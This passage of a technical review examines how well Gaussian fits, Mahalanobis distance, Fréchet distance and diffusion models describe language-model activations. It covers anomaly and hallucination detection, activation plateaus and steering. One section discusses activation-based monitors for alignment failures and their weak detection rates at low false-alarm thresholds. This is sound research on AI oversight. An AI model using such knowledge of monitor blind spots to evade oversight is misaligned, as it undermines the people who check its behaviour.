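Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor. Johnston and colleagues suggest that activation-based detectors end up drawing the same distinctions. The correlation shows only that the two detectors succeed on the same tasks, because they could have the same AUROC and flag different inputs. Still, if a poor Gaussian fit had been the main obstacle, the local outlier factor should have done much better on some of the tasks where Mahalanobis distance failed.

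Access to unlabelled test activations made more difference for Mistral. One score rescales activations by the trusted covariance, then finds directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Because it needs a set of test activations, this score suits a review of past behaviour better than a monitor that must catch the first anomaly.

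### Conflicting results for wrong answers

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) found that distance scores did badly at detecting hallucinations, which are statements unsupported by the evidence a model should be using. It compared 46 detection methods on four tasks and three language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The distance scores averaged each response's activations over all its tokens and compared the result with responses from the task's training set. The relative version used C4, a large collection of web text, as its background. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

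| Score | Ignoring a supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust covariance after kernel PCA | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Low probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

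Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response needn't be atypical, because the same model generates it in the same way as any other response. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not 0.27, which means hallucinated responses were usually closer to the mean than the others.

Response length could explain much of the reversal. An average over more tokens varies less, so long responses tend to be closer to the mean. Long responses also contained hallucinations more often in the task with a supplied text. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Length can't explain the result for long factual answers, where the number of tokens was uninformative. Each task had only about 1,000 training examples for at least 4,096 coordinates, so the distances depend on how the software handled a covariance matrix with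 no inverse.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, got much better results with almost the same score. They changed the names and numbers in mathematical, financial and engineering problems while keeping each problem's logic fixed. For each problem, they fitted a Gaussian to the averaged activations of 200 correct responses to other versions of that problem. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

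| Score | Mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest correct response | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Fewest token edits from a correct response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The choice of trusted set probably accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. Mondorf and colleagues compared each response with correct solutions to nearly the same problem, so a large distance usually meant a departure from the right method. Agnimo and colleagues used a task's whole training set, where a typical response may well be wrong. On the short factual questions, 86% to 93% of the models' test answers were incorrect. If the training answers were wrong about as often, closeness to the mean did not indicate that an answer was correct.

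Counting token edits worked almost as well as Mahalanobis distance in *LPDS*, so the wording of the responses may contain much of the signal. The covariance matrix was far from accurate because it was estimated from only 200 samples for 4,096 coordinates. Mahalanobis distance could still rank responses well because wrong answers differed so much from correct ones.

### When the simple score is good enough

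A poor Gaussian fit does little harm if unusual inputs move activations much farther than ordinary variation does. Johnston and colleagues measured the relative size of this shift as the squared distance between the normal and anomalous means, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. When the shift is large, even a crude covariance estimate can rank inputs correctly, and a threshold set on held-out data controls the false-alarm rate. A better description of the trusted distribution may not help if the shift is very small.

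The simple Mahalanobis score can also be useful alongside other detectors. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined it with perplexity and a guard model, which is a language model trained to recognize unsafe behaviour. Adding the Mahalanobis and perplexity scores raised the share of failures detected by an average of 7 percentage points. The Mahalanobis score helped most on datasets whose activations lay far from the line between the guard model's safe and unsafe examples, probably because the guard model had learned to recognize differences along that line and the score could detect differences in other directions.

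For robot-control models, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends Mahalanobis distance as the default after comparing it with two learned alternatives. One performed about as well on most tasks, and the other, based on a flow, was inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance needs no extra training and is much simpler to implement.

These arguments support using the score as a low-compute first filter, but not relying on it to catch a rare and serious failure. If normal and anomalous scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a score with the AUROC of 0.816 reported for Mistral would catch only about 15% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

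## Comparing artificial activations with real ones

A Gaussian fitted to real activations can generate artificial ones as well as score real ones, and generating them is a stricter test of the fit. If the artificial activations differ from real ones in ways that matter, the Gaussian doesn't capture some of the real activations' structure. Researchers either compare the statistics of the two sets or put the artificial activations into the network and measure how its output changes.

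### The Fréchet distance

The usual statistical score is the Fréchet distance. For two sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the power ½ is a matrix square root. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but machine-learning papers usually report it in this form.) If both sets have the same principal directions, with variances λᵢ and κᵢ, the second term becomes (√λ₁ − √κ₁)² + … + (√λ_d − √κ_d)². The four toy tokens have variances 4 and 1, so their distance from a round cloud with the same mean and variances 1 and 1 is (2 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 1.

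For two Gaussians, the formula gives the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For other distributions, it can give a value far below the true minimum because it uses only means and covariances. For example, the round Gaussian cloud and the circle of radius √2 from the earlier table have a Fréchet distance of zero, although turning the cloud into the circle takes an average squared movement of 0.46.

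Samples from a Gaussian fit therefore get the best possible score, apart from sampling error, even when their distribution has the wrong shape. For example, samples from the Gaussian fit to the earlier scale mixture get this score even though the fit's tails are badly wrong.

Two sets of real activations have a distance above zero because their sample covariances differ. A reported distance between artificial and real activations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two real sets. For Gaussian data with n activations in each set and equal variance in d directions, that distance is about Td/(2n), where T is the total variance. With 50,000 activations in each set, it is about 2% of T for d = 2,048 and 4% for d = 4,096.

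### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used the Fréchet distance to judge a much more flexible generator. Their Generative Latent Prior, or GLP, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They trained it as follows:

1. Run a language model on web text and record a billion residual-stream activations at its middle layer, leaving out BOS tokens.
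2. Standardize each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Mix each activation z with Gaussian noise ε to get (1 − t)z + tε, for a random t between 0 and 1.
4. Train a network to predict ε − z from the mixture and t.

To generate an activation, GLP starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in small steps, using its prediction at each step. It consists of feed-forward blocks without attention, because it models one token at a time. This design does not restrict the distribution to a Gaussian or to combinations of fixed directions.

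The table gives the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. The sparse autoencoders' task was easier because they reconstructed real activations instead of generating new ones.

| Source of activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 3.3 or 3.4 billion parameters | 0.53 | 5.93 |
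| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP came much closer to the floor than the autoencoder did for Llama 1B, but only modestly closer for Llama 8B. Luo and colleagues also plotted the Llama 8B activations along their two leading principal directions, where GLP samples became hard to distinguish from real activations after about 20 generation steps. The autoencoder's reconstructions looked equally realistic in such a plot, so passing this check isn't very informative.

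### The missing Gaussian baseline

Luo and colleagues did not include a fitted Gaussian in the comparison, but we can estimate its score. A Gaussian fitted to a large separate sample would score about 0.22 on Llama 1B, the same as real activations. If it were fitted to the 50,000 reference activations themselves, only the sampling error of the generated set would remain, so its score would fall by about half and it would appear more realistic than real activations.

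The distances in the table are therefore no evidence that GLP learned anything beyond the mean and covariance, and they suggest that it didn't reproduce even those exactly. Part of the gap between GLP's distance and the floor may come from how the rows were chosen. GLP was trained on all tokens, which gives long documents more weight, while the reference set contained one token per document.

Replacing real activations while the language model runs is a more informative test. Luo and colleagues mixed each activation with an equal amount of noise, used GLP to remove the noise, and put the result back into Llama 8B. This raised the model's loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. However, this still tests reconstruction, which is easier than generation because the mixture contains much information about the original activation.

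A Gaussian model could also remove the noise, without a neural network. If the standardized activations have variance λ along a principal direction, the equivalent Gaussian procedure adds noise of variance 1 and multiplies the sum by √(λ/(λ + 1)). This keeps 95% of the original value where λ = 9, but only 30% where λ = 0.1. We can't tell how much of GLP's success comes from the covariance and how much from finer structure without knowing how much this procedure would raise the loss.

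Steering a model by adding a strong concept vector to its activations often makes its text incoherent, possibly because the resulting activations are unlike any real ones. Luo and colleagues added noise to steered activations and then removed it with GLP. In tests with 500 autoencoder features and three personality traits, the resulting text expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency, as rated by a language model. For positive sentiment in Llama 8B, they could use a steering vector a third longer without losing fluency.

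The longer vector is weak evidence by itself that GLP helps, because removing the noise may also remove some of the steering. The better trade-off between concept and fluency is stronger evidence. But the Gaussian filter would also shrink the parts of a steering vector that lie along low-variance directions, so it might produce some of the same benefit.

GLP's internal units provide better evidence that it learned more than a covariance matrix. For 113 yes-or-no concepts in Llama 8B, the best single GLP unit had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best neuron in the language model's own feed-forward layers and 0.77 for the best coordinate of the residual stream. A linear Gaussian filter would have no comparable units. This result doesn't establish that GLP's samples look real.

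GLP takes no description of the activation it should produce. A later model, *UniSteer* (2026), learns to generate activations from instructions in ordinary language, so the same model can steer towards many behaviours.

### Plateaus around real activations

Researchers can also compare artificial activations with real ones by how the network responds to them, rather than by chosen statistics. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and replaced the last token's activation at an early layer. The replacement was either a real activation or a random draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations. They then moved each replacement gradually in a random direction and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

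The model's predictions barely changed until a real activation had turned by about 40 degrees, but they began to change as soon as a Gaussian sample turned. The region around a real activation where the predictions barely change is called an activation plateau. The Gaussian samples would have had a Fréchet distance near zero from real activations, so this difference is direct evidence that a Gaussian fit misses something that affects the model's behaviour.

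Heimersheim and Mendel interpreted plateaus as a sign of error correction. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere slightly and the network has to suppress the resulting noise. A reader of their report objected that the results would follow without superposition, provided that the model works properly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim accepted that the results don't require superposition, but thought they still required some form of error correction. The dispute doesn't affect the test of the Gaussian, because even if GPT-2 merely behaves oddly on vectors it never produces, the result shows that Gaussian samples are such vectors.

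Covariance does affect the model's response, though. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to random directions drawn equally from all dimensions than to random directions with the covariance of real activations. Comparing a method only with the first kind of direction can therefore make it look better or worse than it is. For example, earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the output far more than a random shift of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that most of this difference disappeared when the random shifts had the covariance of real activations.

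### Moving towards an artificial activation

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested artificial activations built from autoencoder features as well as Gaussian samples. Each started from a real activation with its active features and their strengths:

- The random version replaced the features with arbitrary ones.
- The frequency-matched version replaced them with features that are active about equally often.
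- The structured version also imitated the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

They moved 1,000 real activations step by step towards each kind of target and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. The table compares the distribution of these steps with the distribution for real targets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Fixed steps all cover the same distance, while 100 relative steps always lead exactly to the target.

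| Target | Mean, fixed steps | KS, fixed steps | Mean, relative steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Gaussian sample | 52 | 0.44 | 65 | 0.62 |
| Random features | 51 | 0.39 | 55 | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched features | 50 | 0.31 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Structured features | 43 | 0.11 | 56 | 0.22 |

With relative steps, the change occurred roughly halfway between two real activations, but much later on the way from a real activation to a Gaussian sample. Activations built from features were closer to real ones on this measure.

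Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are not arbitrary collections of features. The results with fixed steps support this, but the structured version did better partly because its targets lay closer to the starting point. With relative steps, the random features came slightly closer to the result for real activations than the structured ones did.

A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They moved each kind of activation towards a Gaussian sample and recorded how soon the output changed by a set amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured activations did about as badly as Gaussian samples, and frequency-matched ones did worse. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. An artificial activation can therefore behave like a real one when other activations are moved towards it, but not when it is the starting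 point.

Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that moving an activation towards a target also removes the original activation, because the direction is the target minus the starting activation. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. Over about 2 million tokens in GPT-2 small, moving along differences between real activations had almost the same effect on the output as moving along differences between Gaussian samples. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in its finding that the output is especially sensitive to movement towards real activations.

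This weakens the case that such directions are special, but it may not invalidate the comparison of targets. A path towards a real activation leads to a point with its own plateau, whereas the difference between two unrelated activations doesn't lead to any particular activation. The plateau experiments avoid the problem more clearly because they vary the starting point but keep the kind of movement the same. Together, the results suggest that covariance predicts the average effect of a direction fairly well but doesn't determine which points have plateaus.

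### Later work on plateaus

All of these tests used GPT-2 small, mostly at one layer. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) describes similar regions of activation space, where the output changes little. They appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network computes one fixed linear function. Unlike those regions, they correspond to differences in meaning.

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word, such as "big" and "in", and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the attention layers' outputs constant during the movement made little difference, but holding the feed-forward layers' outputs constant eliminated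 the plateaus.

For some pairs, the output changed steadily from one end to the other, with no plateau. A missing plateau around a single vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector is artificial. The test requires many vectors of each kind, as in Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments.

Models can also suppress larger disturbances. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the effect of an injected steering vector along its own direction shrank exponentially over the following layers. The effect was measured in absolute size, so the decline isn't just a result of the residual stream's norm growing. When a generator's samples pass through several layers and raise the loss only slightly, this kind of correction may be part of the reason, so the small increase is weaker evidence that the samples resemble real activations.

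Luo and colleagues didn't apply the plateau test to GLP. Doing so would be a good next step, because the test uses activations generated from pure noise, and Gaussian samples have already failed it. If GLP samples had plateaus as flat as those around real activations, that would be much stronger evidence of realism than any Fréchet distance.

### Sensitivity that no covariance matrix can describe

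Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of plateaus. They took two directions at right angles and found how far they could move a real activation along each before the change in a late layer crossed a threshold. Call these distances s₁ and s₂. They then tried mixtures with components a and b along the two directions, and fitted the boundary of the plateau with

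(a/s₁)^p + (b/s₂)^p = 1.

If p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse. If p is larger, the boundary bulges outwards, and a mixture has to be larger than either pure direction to have the same effect. The last column of the table gives the extra size, calculated from p, that an even mixture needs when s₁ = s₂. The exponents are averages over pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size needed |
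|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting texts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions found by maximizing their effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Averaged differences of random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Leading principal directions | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The contrasting texts differed in one respect, such as using "he" or "she". The result for these directions held in five other models, with different layers and different measures of the response. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

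Any measure of the form vᵀAv with a fixed matrix A, such as Mahalanobis distance, gives p = 2. Such a measure can make some directions more sensitive than others, but it can't make many different features all stand out from their mixtures. So even a perfectly estimated covariance matrix wouldn't capture this property of the model. The leading principal directions didn't stand out at all.

The effect is small in this comparison, at most 6%, perhaps partly because the chosen directions only approximate the model's true features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

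Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction that protects specific features, but they note that it could also occur because real activations lie on a curved surface and the network pushes nearby points back onto it. Searching for high values of p doesn't seem to be enough to discover features, because in preliminary trials it found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

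### Variance is not importance

A direction's effect on the output depends on how much activations vary along it and how sensitive the model is to that variation. For small changes, the average effect is roughly the variance multiplied by the sensitivity, meaning the change in output per unit of squared movement along the direction. A direction with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001 has an effect of 0.1. One with variance 0.1 and sensitivity 10 has an effect of 1, ten times as large despite having a thousandth of the variance.

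In Quemy's experiment with GPT-2 small, keeping only the 32 directions with 99% of the variance made the model's predictions far worse. If a generator reproduced those directions exactly and left the rest constant, the Fréchet distance between its output and the real activations would be only 1% of the total variance. Artificial activations can therefore be close to real ones in Fréchet distance and still make the model's predictions much worse.

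Mahalanobis distance has the opposite bias, giving more weight to directions with little variance, whether or not the model uses them. Neither distance accounts for the later layers, which determine how sensitive the model is to changes along each direction.

Measuring sensitivity directly requires many extra runs of the network, and the results depend on which disturbances one tries. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compared networks by their sensitivity instead of the similarity of their activations. For small image classifiers trained independently, this method correctly matched corresponding layers in up to 85.1% of cases. The best activation-based methods were still more accurate, so sensitivity complements them but doesn't replace them.

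### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argue more generally that methods that use only one layer's activations are likely to find patterns that describe those activations well but play no part in the model's computation. This objection covers covariance, PCA and sparse autoencoders.

One example is a model that receives two numbers, x and y. In the data, the pairs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as independent. The curve is a real pattern in the activations, so a good generator would have to reproduce it, even though the model doesn't use it.

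Another example has four objects: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Suppose they are equally common and their activations lie at (±1, ±1), with colour along one axis and shape along the other. Both covariance eigenvalues are 1, so PCA can't distinguish these axes from any rotated pair. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn four features, one for each object, because then only one feature is active at a time. If later layers read colour and shape separately, neither method finds the variables the model uses. The activations would be the same if later layers treated the four objects as separate categories.

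Experiments are a good way to check a feature that someone has already found. If changing the feature changes the output as expected, the model probably uses it. However, researchers need to know what change to expect, and a direction that merely resembles the true one might also pass the test.

Others reply that a description doesn't have to match the model's own variables to be useful. People learn something from finding that a model represents red squares, even if it represents colour and shape separately. The Apollo researchers answer that this argument would equally justify using the raw coordinates, which describe the activations with no error. That answer seems too strong, because raw coordinates are much harder to interpret, but it is a fair response to anyone who claims that an accurate description of activations is automatically an explanation of the model.

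The Apollo researchers recommend studying activations together with information about the computation, such as gradients, the activations of several layers, or the weights. They don't regard their examples as proof that studying activations must fail. Using more layers isn't always enough, because a pattern the network doesn't use can pass through many of them intact. In the example with x and y, a later layer that only rotates the activations would preserve the curve.

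In the same example, the two ways of judging artificial activations can give different results. A generator that drew x and y independently would produce points far from the curve, and a good statistical test would reject them. But a test based on the model's response might accept them, because the model would process them like any other pair.

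## Whether a model has a stable reference distribution of activations

Detecting unusual activations and judging artificial ones both require a reference distribution, meaning a distribution of activations that counts as normal. A model's weights don't supply one. They fix a function from text to activations, so the distribution at any layer is the distribution of the input text carried through that function. Different text gives a different distribution, and repeating one prompt shrinks it to a single point. (The Gaussian limit for wide random networks doesn't help, because its randomness comes from the weights.)

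Suppose prose and code each produce activations with variance 1 in 200 directions, and their means are 20 units apart along one of those directions. The participation ratio of a pooled sample depends on the proportion of prose to code.

| Share of code | Variance along the line between the means | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 200 |
| 1% | 5 | 186 |
| 10% | 37 | 36 |
| 50% | 101 | 8.7 |

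Distances also depend on the mix of text in the reference sample. If the sample contains only prose, its activations have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, while code activations average 600, so a detector would flag nearly all code. If half of the sample is code, prose and code both average exactly 200, even though the model is the same.

### Candidate sources of normal text

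The pretraining corpus is an obvious choice, because training fitted the weights to it. The corpus is public for some models, such as Pythia. When it isn't, as with Llama, researchers substitute public web text such as FineWeb. Once further training has turned a model into a chat assistant, the corpus is less representative of its inputs, because users send it conversations instead of web pages.

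A model's own outputs can serve as a reference even when its training corpus isn't available. If the model had learned the corpus perfectly, texts sampled without a prompt from its exact predicted probabilities would follow the same distribution as the corpus, and so would give the same distribution of activations. Real models can be far from this ideal. For *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024), the forum user tailcalled generated 1,291 texts from Llama 3 8B without a prompt, most of which were maths exercises. The sampling settings also affect what a model writes, so they are part of the reference's definition.

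Deployment traffic, the conversations a model has with its users, is the most relevant source of reference data for a monitor that judges those conversations. But it changes whenever the users or the product change, and outside researchers usually can't see it. It may also contain the behaviour that the monitor should catch. A reference for anomaly detection has to be trusted as well as typical, because common behaviour isn't always correct. For example, the models answered most of Agnimo and colleagues' short factual questions wrongly.

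The best source therefore depends on the question. Relative Mahalanobis distance even uses two references at once, a narrow one and a broad one.

For any source, a smooth density is an idealization, because finite texts can produce only a countable set of points, as in Schulte and Rügamer's argument about intrinsic dimension. Any smooth density, including a Gaussian, gives this whole set a probability of zero. A density can still describe how much of the data falls in regions that are large compared with the gaps between points. This is enough for most purposes, but not for claims about which activations are possible.

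### Language, topic and token position

The mix of languages in the sample text can determine the leading directions of a covariance matrix. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) tested four language models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters on 1,200 short sentences in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The sentences expressed 40 properties, such as being hot, from ten domains. In the original activations, cosine similarity grouped the sentences mainly by language.

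Removing the five to eight leading principal directions made similarities in meaning easier to detect. One test used the cosine similarity of activations from halfway through each model to find a sentence's match among 40 candidates in another language. Removing the leading directions raised the success rate from 22.5% to 60.8% in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 22.0% to 33.0% in Gemma 4 E4B, the model that improved least. A sample in one language has no variation between languages, so its leading directions would probably differ. The number of distinct words in a sample can have a similar effect, as the comparison of nouns and prepositions showed.

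The experiment by tailcalled tested whether different texts use different parts of the activation space. The method had three steps:

1. Collect the residual-stream vectors for one text, from every token and all 32 layers, and find their principal directions without centring.
2. Rerun the model with each layer's output restricted to the n leading directions.
3. Find the smallest n at which the model gives the text at least its original probability.

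A short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. For pairs drawn from four texts, subspaces of a and b dimensions overlapped by about ab/4,096, as two random subspaces would. This suggests that texts share no special directions, which surprised tailcalled, because all English text should have some structure in common.

The larger sample of 1,291 texts, however, showed a good deal of shared structure. Some directions were used by nearly all of the texts, and the least-used direction by about half. If the subspaces were independent and random, the counts for all directions would be within about 5% of their average. Comparing a few pairs could easily miss this structure, because such unequal use would probably raise the average overlap by only a few percent.

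The result is weak evidence in either direction. As tailcalled points out, the method pools all layers and involves many arbitrary choices, such as ranking directions by size instead of by their effect on the output. A text's length also limits the dimension of its subspace. An 80-token text gives only 2,560 vectors across 32 layers, which can't span all 4,096 dimensions whatever the text is about.

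Token position matters even within one sentence, and not only because of massive activations at the start. Godoy Ortiz compared phrases that became more specific, such as "environmental audit report", with phrases that only gained description, such as "written dated report", and measured the volume for each phrase from 16 differently worded sentences. In three models, the change in log-volume differed between the two kinds of phrase by 9 to 13 units late in the sentence, but by only 1 to 3 units at the final full stop. A reference built from final tokens would therefore miss most of this difference.

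Each layer also needs its own reference, because every layer adds to the residual stream. In the same study, cosine similarity ranked sentence pairs strictly by relatedness in 19% to 76% of a model's layers, even after the leading directions were removed.

### How the spectrum changes during training

Even when the text is fixed, the distribution of activations changes as the weights change. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 FineWeb sequences through successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They computed the effective rank and the decay exponent from last-token activations at the final layer. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases.

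| Phase | Effective rank | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls quickly | the learning rate is still rising |
| Expansion | rises two- to threefold | predictions come to match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | falls again | accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rises sharply |

The same phases appeared at intermediate layers, and with different sample sizes, sequence lengths and datasets. This is good evidence for the order of the phases in these two model families, but it doesn't show that the effective rank is independent of the text. OLMo-2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and compression in later stages of training.

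Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear classifier. The classifier first separated the common classes, then expanded its representation, and finally separated the rare classes by reusing directions that were already dominant. The phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the representation only expanded until it levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in the representation. But the classifier is much simpler than a transformer, so these conditions are only a possible cause of the phases in language models.

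Across checkpoints, accuracy on a set of science questions correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. *NerVE* found the opposite relationship inside feed-forward layers. These correlations over the course of training don't show that a particular effective dimension is best.

Further training changes the spectrum again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, through three stages. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This stage raised the model's chance of solving a competition maths problem within 16 attempts but lowered its chance within 256. That pattern would be consistent with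 a narrower range of outputs, but its link to the fall in effective rank is only a correlation.

Effective rank is computed from the covariance spectrum, which contains no information about directions, so two checkpoints can have equal effective ranks even if a reference distribution from one doesn't carry over to the other. If the principal directions rotated between checkpoints, a Gaussian fitted to activations from the first could fit those from the second poorly, even if the spectra matched.

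### From a base model to its instruct version

A more direct test of stability is to apply a description learned from one model to another model. Luo and colleagues did this with GLP, their diffusion model of activations, and with a sparse autoencoder. Both were trained on activations from the base version of Llama 8B, before it was trained to follow instructions. The table gives the increase in loss when their reconstructions replaced the real activations in each version.

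| Method | Base model | Instruct model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.0513 | 0.0860 | 0.0347 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.1976 | 0.2224 | 0.0248 |

Both methods' errors rose by a small absolute amount on the instruct model, and GLP did better there than the autoencoder did on the base model. Much of what the methods had learned therefore still applied after fine-tuning. But GLP's error grew by 68%, compared with 13% for the autoencoder. GLP may have learned finer details that fine-tuning then changed.

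The test used the same web text for both versions, in sequences of at most 128 tokens, so it shows only the effect of changing the weights. A deployed assistant would also receive different text, including long conversations. The autoencoder result has the same limit because it concerns transfer between models, not between kinds of text.

### Taking the covariance from other sentences

Godoy Ortiz ran the opposite test, keeping each model fixed and changing the sentences used to estimate the covariance. The main analysis averaged activations over each sentence and computed Mahalanobis distances between pairs of sentences. It used only the 128 leading principal directions. With the covariance of all 1,200 sentences, the pairs usually fell into a strict order:

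- Literal translations of the same sentence were closest.
- Sentences about different properties were in the middle.
- Independently worded sentences about the same property were farthest apart.

The last result, which seems counterintuitive, follows from the extra weight that Mahalanobis distance gives to low-variance directions. Activations change along these directions when the wording changes, and along high-variance directions when the topic does.

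Covariance estimates from other sentences gave the following results. The first two rows cover the four models at half depth, and the last covers all the variations tested with averaged activations.

| Source of the covariance | Translations closest | Strict order holds |
|---|---|---|
| Other properties from the same ten domains | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Five domains, with distances measured in the other five | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
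| All variations | 92 of 92 | 41 of 92 |

The translations were also closest when the covariance came from 3,840 sentences written for a different purpose. This held for all four models, with both averaged and last-token activations.

The group averages stayed in order in all 92 variations, but the strict order often failed by a small margin. When it did, the middle and outer groups overlapped by an average of 5% of the distance between the closest and farthest groups. The strict order was already fragile with the original covariance, where the gap between the middle and outer groups was only 6–17% of that distance.

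Large differences can therefore persist when the reference changes, even if small ones don't. The result that persists is also easy to get, since literal translations ought to be close under almost any sensible distance. The failure across domains matters more for anomaly detection, because new inputs may well concern topics missing from the reference sample.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

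If normal activations are defined as those that some prompt can produce, steered activations almost never qualify, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Prompts can produce only countably many activations, so adding a steering vector drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them.

Real steering vectors aren't random. A common method subtracts the average activation for one group of texts from the average for another, so the vector depends on the same weights as the activations. The proof for this case treats the weights as random instead:

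1. Take any two prompts. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation for the first and the ordinary activation for the second, as a function of the model's weights. The two activations match only if g = 0.
2. If the network's nonlinear functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point, then so is g.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
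4. For each pair of prompts, the proof constructs one set of weights for which g isn't zero. The weights that give a match therefore have no volume.
5. Randomly chosen initial weights then have a probability of zero of giving a match, even when all pairs of prompts count, because there are only countably many.

An earlier theorem shows that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, both at the initial weights and after any finite number of training steps. Someone could still choose a vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

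The proof's assumptions include smooth activation functions, such as GELU but not ReLU, and arithmetic with unlimited precision. Real models round their numbers, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than vectors with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, so some prompts must produce the same vector at their last token. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether any prompt produces a given steered activation in a real model, though these shared vectors don't show that one does.

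A more important limit is that the theorem concerns exact equality. A steering vector a billionth of the usual length would also move activations to points that no prompt produces, although the model's behaviour would hardly change. Samples from a Gaussian fit are almost surely unreachable too, however good the fit. Being unreachable is therefore no evidence that an activation is unusual in a way that affects the model. Whether it is depends on how far the activation lies from ordinary ones and how the network responds to it.

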